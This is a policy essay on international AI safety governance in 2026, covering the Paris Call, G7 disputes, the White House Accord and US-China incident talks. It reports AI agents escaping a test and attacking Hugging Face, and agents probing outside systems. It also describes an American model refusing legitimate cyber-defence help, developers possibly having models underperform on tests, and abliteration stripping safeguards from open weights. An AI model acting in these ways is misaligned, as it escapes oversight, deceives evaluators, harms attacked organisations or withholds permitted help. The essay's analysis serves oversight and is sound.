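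Access to the models was probably a bigger obstacle. A testing group is of little use unless its members can examine the strongest models, most of which are American. *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reported on 25 September that the American government wanted to examine new models before anyone else. Joint testing would have given French, German and Italian officials a claim to examine models that Washington had just asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold from the British. The reported withdrawal of that request in October suggests that the administration could accept allied testing case by case, but it had less reason to accept a standing arrangement that would limit its later choices.

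The United States also had little to lose by waiting, because it takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and will then set the agenda itself. Le Hénanff proposed returning to the talks in December, the last month of the French presidency, but it is unclear whether they resumed. She said France would meanwhile continue with its European partners, using INESIA, its national AI evaluation institute, and Inria, its public research institute for digital science.

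American officials accepted some G7 work on AI. On 15 October, five days before the digital ministers met, the G7's finance ministers agreed to hold exercises simulating AI-driven cyber attacks. Finance ministries and central banks will test their existing procedures and then revise their manuals, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*. Private banks may also take part.

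The finance ministers had the advantages of an established channel and instructions from the leaders at Évian to work on the subject. Their plan also required nothing from AI developers, since officials can practise responding to an attack on a bank without access to a frontier model. So Washington agreed to prepare for attacks with the other members, but not to examine with them the models that might be used in those attacks.

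### The American alternative

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the term he now wants federal agencies to use for AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

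The White House official who rejected the French plan pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton. The official said it brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of models. The force may prove important, but its published purpose is both to promote AI and to control it, and allied governments have no part in it.

The accord has one clear advantage over anything France achieved, because it includes Google, Meta and xAI. An auditor inside a company might also learn more than a foreign institute that gets a few weeks with a finished model. But if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits, the auditor has a reason not to upset its client.

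Some developers had asked for more. After incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Boursorama's *Des sénateurs américains avertissent la Maison Blanche*. In September Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would too, the news agency ANI reported.

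A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so each needs to know that the others are slowing down too. Evaluators working inside the companies could check this. But two companies admitting evaluators would not be enough to police a slowdown across the industry. The other leading developers would have to take part, and they would probably need a government to settle disputes between them.

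Two senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds, were also dissatisfied with the administration's progress. In October they urged Clayton to develop a national strategy. In November they wrote to him that the country's defences were not keeping up with AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws. They asked for strict security standards for autonomous agents and argued that the country could not rely on individual companies to solve the problem. Their letters suggest that the United States did not yet have a finished policy for its allies to wait for, which makes its request that they wait harder to accept.

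### Who signed the Paris Call?

Macron gathered about 50 people in Paris and by video on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

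The declaration was open to new signatories, so those three may have joined late. But the nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so Dutch officials may have confused participants with signatories. Global News also lists Japan among the first governments to endorse the text. The British government's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), describes Burnham's part in the meeting but does not mention a signature. Depending on which list is right, two or four of the seven G7 governments signed.

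Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list adds Sakana AI and four research or civil society groups, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. If Sakana AI did sign, eight of the twelve companies at the Évian lunch support the declaration. The other four, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Sarvam AI, are on neither list.

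Germany and Italy are on neither list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but that the United States did not sign. China, which had agreed in September to hold separate AI talks with the United States, did not sign either. Al Bayan noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative, which is odd because the European Commission has legal powers over frontier developers.

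At least one government in the meeting, the American one, made no commitment, although Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" (as translated in NDTV, 2026).

### What the signatories promised

#### Risk evaluation and a public repository

Governments, researchers and developers promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It should cover misuse, especially in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that act with growing independence or behave in ways their developers did not intend. The signatories want common technical standards and test methods to support the framework, and they see a role for the international network of institutes. They did not adopt a specific test, danger level or starting date.

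The signatories were more specific about publishing results. They agreed to release the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. It could hold test results, risk assessments, benchmarking tools and instructions for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

The repository could be quite useful, because a reader who wants to compare two models currently has to work through two companies' separate documents. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as sensitive. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen should stay secret, but a company might also want to hold back an embarrassing score. The signatories did not say who would decide, or who would host the repository.

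#### Safety standards and outside testing

The declaration's most demanding sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or accepted. Those authorities would supervise developers throughout a model's life, with independent third-party evaluation.

The sentence adds little to developers' existing legal duties in the EU. In the United States, there may be no federal standard for them to comply with. To make the sentence effective, a government without a standard would first have to write or recognise one.

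Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already chooses its own testers and decides how much they see could probably continue doing so.

#### Shutdown mechanisms

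Developers committed to mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down their models, including during training and internal use, so the commitment also covers unreleased models. It is a direct response to the summer's incidents and probably the most concrete promise the companies made.

The signatories did not agree on what should trigger a shutdown, how quickly it must work or who should test it. The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models.

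The signatories also acknowledged that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, for example through abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. The declaration calls for attention to this risk and for preserving the benefits of open models for research, but it does not propose a way to do both. This may be because both OpenAI and Hugging Face had to accept the text.

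#### Incident alerts and whistleblowers

The third part of the declaration, on early warning, is cautiously worded. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones. They would also explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Unlike the EU's code of practice, the declaration sets no deadline for reporting an incident.

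The agreement covers warning signs as well as completed attacks. For instance, a developer might tell others that its agents had started probing systems outside a test, before any of them got in. Such a warning would have been valuable in July. Governments also committed to offer confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without fear of retaliation. Staff often know about a problem before outsiders do, so these channels may prove more useful than they look if governments protect the people who use them.

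#### Liability

In the declaration, governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country, both to protect the people harmed and to give AI companies legal certainty.

These aims can conflict. A law that made developers pay for all harm their models caused would be clear and would protect victims, but the companies would much prefer a law that capped their payments, which would also be clear. The signatories did not choose between the two, and did not settle how a French hospital, for example, would claim compensation from an American developer if the two countries' laws differed.

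Even the summary of priorities was apparently still changing on the day. The copy published in Ottawa lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as needing immediate results. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy also list verification. The addition is welcome, but the signatories did not name anyone to do it.

### How the autumn's agreements compare

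Canada and the United Kingdom also renewed a partnership on AI security that autumn. They plan to work on compatible security standards, share information through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. None of the arrangements in the table, including this one, creates a legal duty to test a model or report an incident.

| Arrangement | Who accepted it | Main content | Who checks |
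|---|---|---|---|
| G7 finance ministers' plan, 15 October | G7 finance ministers | Exercises simulating AI-driven cyber attacks | Finance authorities review their own procedures |
| Chair's summary, 20 October | France, as host | Options for closer coordination, including a high-level group | Nobody |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Trump and six American companies | Internal controls, board committees and outside audits | External auditors |
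| British-Canadian partnership | Canada and the United Kingdom | Work on standards, information sharing and evaluations | The two governments |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six to nine governments, nine or ten companies, and research and civil society groups | Common evaluation framework, public repository, shutdown mechanisms and work on incident alerts | Nobody yet, though independent evaluators and national authorities should have a role |

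The accord and the Paris Call overlap despite the dispute between the two governments. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted both, and both arrangements involve outsiders examining a company's work. An auditor's report for the White House could in principle supply results for the Paris repository. But for now, a company can satisfy each arrangement separately, and foreign governments have no right to see the American auditors' findings.

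### Is the Paris Call worth having without penalties?

Critics mostly accept the declaration's aims but doubt that anyone will carry them out. Libnanews (2026) pointed out that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, so two companies could run the same test, get the same alarming result and make opposite decisions about release.

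Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents. But without regulators to follow up, he said, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." The Hiroshima Process supports his point, because three years after its voluntary code, many of the same companies were again promising outside testing and information about incidents.

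ABC Color reported that French officials presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim is hard to reconcile with the frontier safety commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, which the Paris Call cites. The Paris Call may be the first document to combine promises by companies and governments, but it is a smaller step than the announcement implied.

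There is still a decent case for the Paris Call. Binding national rules require a law, and an international rule would need American consent, which is currently unavailable. The Paris Call took less than five months from the lunch at Évian, and on paper it commits American companies to cooperation that their own government declined. Those companies also have commercial reasons to keep their word, since European and Canadian customers worry about depending on them.

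Voluntary rules can also prepare the way for law, as they did for the North American electricity grid. A common reporting format would save time if governments later required companies to use it. The grid precedent supports starting with voluntary standards, but not waiting to see whether they are enough, because Congress made the grid's rules enforceable only after a major blackout.

The signatories also have different expectations. Libnanews reports that Takaichi supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Burnham offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute and wants to advance international standards through the G20 in 2027. Both positions allow test results to be shared without a single regulator.

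The repository is therefore the best place to start. The governments that signed could publish results from their own institutes without waiting for Washington or for the companies to permit a new law. The public could also easily judge the declaration by checking which developers had contributed and which tests they had left out.

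## Can a coalition without China contain these risks?

A coalition of democracies could control most of the world's advanced chips and agree on safeguards for the strongest closed models, but it could not stop people from downloading Chinese open-weight models. In American government tests, the best of these were only about six to eight months behind the frontier. Safeguards that only members apply would therefore mostly delay these risks. China is building its own AI organisation, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. It has also agreed with the United States to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incident alerts. The next round of talks was due in November, but as of early December neither government appears to have announced that it took place.

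### The argument for a club

Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies well before Évian, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its supply chain, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in return for their support. He hoped that even its adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

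A few governments with similar interests should be able to agree on a test or a safeguard faster than all 193 members of the United Nations. Control of the chip supply gives them something to offer countries that join. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI attributes about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. Companies anywhere in the world would have to meet the coalition's standards to sell to such a large part of the market.

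The G7 did something similar in 1989, when it set up the Financial Action Task Force to write rules against money laundering. It lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries more cautiously. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, and China joined in 2007. But that took 18 years, and China was always free to adopt the rules and benefit from doing so.

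Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined Pax Silica, the American-led chip alliance, in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. But joining has not settled Dutch policy. Elbalad News, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that after talks in Beijing the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said export controls were for his country to decide and that Congress should not pass its bill on chipmaking equipment. He and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, also promised to keep talking about export controls. Smaller groups can fail to agree too, and the objections of one government out of seven were enough to stop the G7's plan for joint testing.

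### The argument against leaving China out

A terrorist in a member country can use a model from a country outside the coalition, and a contagious virus would spread across the coalition's borders. Rules reduce these dangers only to the extent that they cover the models people can get. Export controls, by contrast, do not need China's consent, because their purpose is to keep chips from China.

Exclusion may also reduce China's willingness to help. Access to chips gives Beijing a reason to cooperate only if it has access to lose or could regain it by cooperating. In Shanghai in July, Graylin and colleagues found that the most frequent Chinese request was for Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export control lists. Their contacts were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. Graylin suggests removing a few non-sensitive companies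 as a conditional trial. Critics answer that Washington would be giving up real restrictions in return for goodwill.

This objection can be overstated, because China has its own reasons to prevent a pandemic or an attack on its power grid. But it may need a reward to share information about its models with a government that is trying to slow their development.

### What the open-weight gap means for safeguards

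CAISI, the American testing centre, based its figures of six to eight months on two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Two older estimates cover open-weight models in general. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they lagged by about three months on average, and that December the British AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months. The figures depend on which skills the tests measure, so a model could be three months behind in programming and a year behind in biology.

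If the lag is six to eight months for all capabilities, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, would arrive between March and May 2027, without OpenAI's restrictions on cyber functions. An open-weight model as useful for biological work as Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, would arrive between December 2026 and February 2027, well before the American policy on DNA screening takes full effect in October 2027.

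A safeguard that lasts six months is still useful if defenders can finish their work in that time. Software companies can use a restricted model to find flaws and release fixes before attackers get an equally good model. Hospitals that are slow to install fixes would gain less. Biological defences generally take years to build, so a delay of a few months is less useful there.

The coalition could try to lengthen the lag. Its developers could do more to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. The American rule on rented chips may already be helping. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that the latest restrictions have slowed work on some Chinese models. Members could also require websites to stop hosting a dangerous model, but copies would still circulate.

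Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an American model refused the company's requests for help with cyber defence, so Hugging Face used China's GLM-5.2 instead. If the coalition had kept Chinese models out, the company would have had one fewer tool for responding to the attack.

Beijing may choose to restrict its models on its own. According to Graylin and colleagues, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, though the heads of Chinese AI companies said they were under no pressure to stop publishing weights. Gulf News reported that by December Beijing had proposed export controls on AI tools that can hack and are trained on sensitive data. If these rules covered published weights, they would do more to contain Chinese models than anything the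 G7 could adopt. But China would probably be acting for its own security and commercial advantage, so the restrictions might not match what the G7 considers dangerous.

### China's offer to other countries

On 17 June 2026, the day of the Évian lunch, China released a white paper on global governance that criticised trade wars and emphasised support for developing countries. At the launch, Wang Yi said China was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). A senior economic official criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to technology. G7 leaders had just spent two days discussing which trusted partners might use American models.

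A month later, on 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Brazil among its reported founders, but no major Western democracy. The next day, President Xi Jinping opened the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in the city. He promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

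These offers are modest, since 5,000 places over five years is 1,000 a year for more than a hundred countries. The larger attraction is that Chinese developers let people download good models for free. A government in Africa or Latin America can run such a model on its own servers, adapt it to local languages, and keep using it if relations with Beijing deteriorate. After the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, American developers could not credibly promise such continued access.

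So far, the organisation focuses mainly on training, infrastructure and access to computing power. Graylin thinks that China intends it as a rival standard-setter, but that in substance it complements UN plans to help poorer countries. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status and take part in any technical work on evaluation.

Few countries outside the G7 and China seem to want an exclusive relationship with either. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and is reportedly a founder of the Chinese organisation. Brazil, also reportedly a founder, sent its leader to Évian a month before signing. America's November chip rule then imposed licence requirements on Brazil and Indonesia, so they have less to lose by working with Beijing.

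### What China requires of its own developers

China regulates AI services more strictly than the US government does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have been legally responsible for the content it produces. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. American developers have no comparable duty under federal law.

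Chinese officials use these powers mostly to control information. People close to the regulators told Graylin that safety in practice means keeping content within state rules, and that misuse for biological or chemical weapons gets comparatively little attention. Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance with those rules. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they place few limits on a developer that publishes model weights for users abroad.

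China's testing bodies are becoming more capable. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, describes them as a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies rather than one national institute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, which compares models on hundreds of tests. The laboratory also develops its own models, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to another developer's model before release. The American and British testers lack that power too, unlike the EU.

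### The UN process

The UN is the only one of these forums that includes the United States, China and every other country. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states invited alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a senior White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority was help for poorer countries, while most other groups were more concerned with safety.

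The dialogue cannot set binding rules, and it currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The 40-member scientific panel has a three-year term and may be more useful. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy recommendations out of its first report because they thought including them would politicise the evidence. An agreed account of the risks would help American and Chinese negotiators, who could cite it without appearing to accept the other side's claims. But the panel relies on published evidence, and companies and governments keep secret much of what they know about dangerous capabilities.

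### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until 2026.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

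Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at the White House a few days later. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the presidents agreed on Trump's name for AI, but Chinese accounts kept the usual term.

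| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Incident channel | Direct alerts about serious incidents | Communication about AI incidents |
| Purpose of the talks | Reduce shared risks, prevent misunderstandings and compare ways of testing models before release | Discuss AI's risks and benefits |
| Human control | Humans always take part in military decisions | AI always stays under human control |

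The American account of the purpose comes from a speech Bessent gave on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one mentions testing before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued for discussing what developers must do before release, which suggests that he did not think the governments had settled it.

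#### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Xi called for closer coordination against its safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be positive. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said the two leaders had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

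Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions. That would be much broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the same summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

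The officials' dialogue was a separate meeting. On 24 November Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it seems to be the only source for that date. The officials may have met without announcing it, the governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, or they may have postponed the talks as relations worsened. On 30 November the Trump administration warned American companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing accused it of smearing the country, according to *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

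### Can rivals agree on one danger at a time?

Graylin and colleagues compare an AI incident agreement to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. Under the agreement, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks. It also required their officers to meet every year to go over what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy. The two governments signed it while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War, about two weeks after the United States mined North Vietnam's main harbour.

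AI agents create a similar danger of misunderstanding. If agents escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect an American attack. An early call from Washington could prevent retaliation, and Beijing would need to make the same call if the agents were Chinese. Both governments benefit from a channel for these calls, even if each wants to win the competition in AI.

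The details are harder to agree on. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Wallstreetcn article from an account affiliated with Chinese state television, lists the open questions: how China and the United States should define a major risk, which incidents they should report, how fast and with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. People on the Chinese negotiating side told the account that there had been too little time for specifics in September.

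The list includes models that escape human control, although Graylin found in July that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in China and that cooperation against people who misuse AI had better prospects. The escape of OpenAI's agents that month may have changed some minds. Xi's emphasis on human control in November also suggests that the subject can now be discussed.

A channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A dispute over tariffs or chips could hold up the AI talks in the same way, because Bessent and He also lead the trade negotiations. Some evidence suggests that the two subjects can be kept apart. Washington announced its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, but both sides still promised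 more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Experts interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cyber security. This may be difficult, because both governments use software flaws to spy on each other and will not want to reveal which ones they know about. Cooperation against bioterrorism involves fewer such conflicts. Neither government gains if a terrorist releases a contagious virus, and a shared list of DNA sequences that sellers should check orders for would reveal little about either country's AI models.

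### How could rivals check on each other?

Arms control agreements work best when each side can see whether the other is complying. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles and relied on satellites to count the silos. Satellite images can reveal the size of a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Chips could in principle save occasional snapshots of a model's weights for inspectors to compare with the training run a company had declared. Each government would then have to trust that the other had not tampered with the chips or hidden some of them.

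The understanding on military decisions may be the hardest to check. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from the outside as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Testing a rival's closed models is not much easier. A developer could submit a weaker version, or train the model to do badly on purpose. Testers with enough access to rule this out might also learn how to copy the model. Open-weight models avoid this problem, since anyone can test the exact file that the public downloads. American and British officials have done so with Kimi K3. However, testers usually get the file when everyone else does, which is too late to stop the release.

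Governments can partly check whether the other side is reporting incidents. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign company, the company may notice, and its government can ask why no warning came. Outsiders would not notice a near miss inside a laboratory, so governments should expect to hear mainly about incidents they could have discovered anyway. Those alerts would still be useful if they arrived a few days before governments would otherwise have found out.

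DNA screening is the easiest of these promises to verify, at least for commercial sellers. If both countries required it, independent testers could order suspicious fragments from suppliers in each and publish how many refused, much as researchers have done with 38 companies. Neither government would have to open laboratories to inspectors or hand over a model, though the tests would not uncover a secret state weapons programme.
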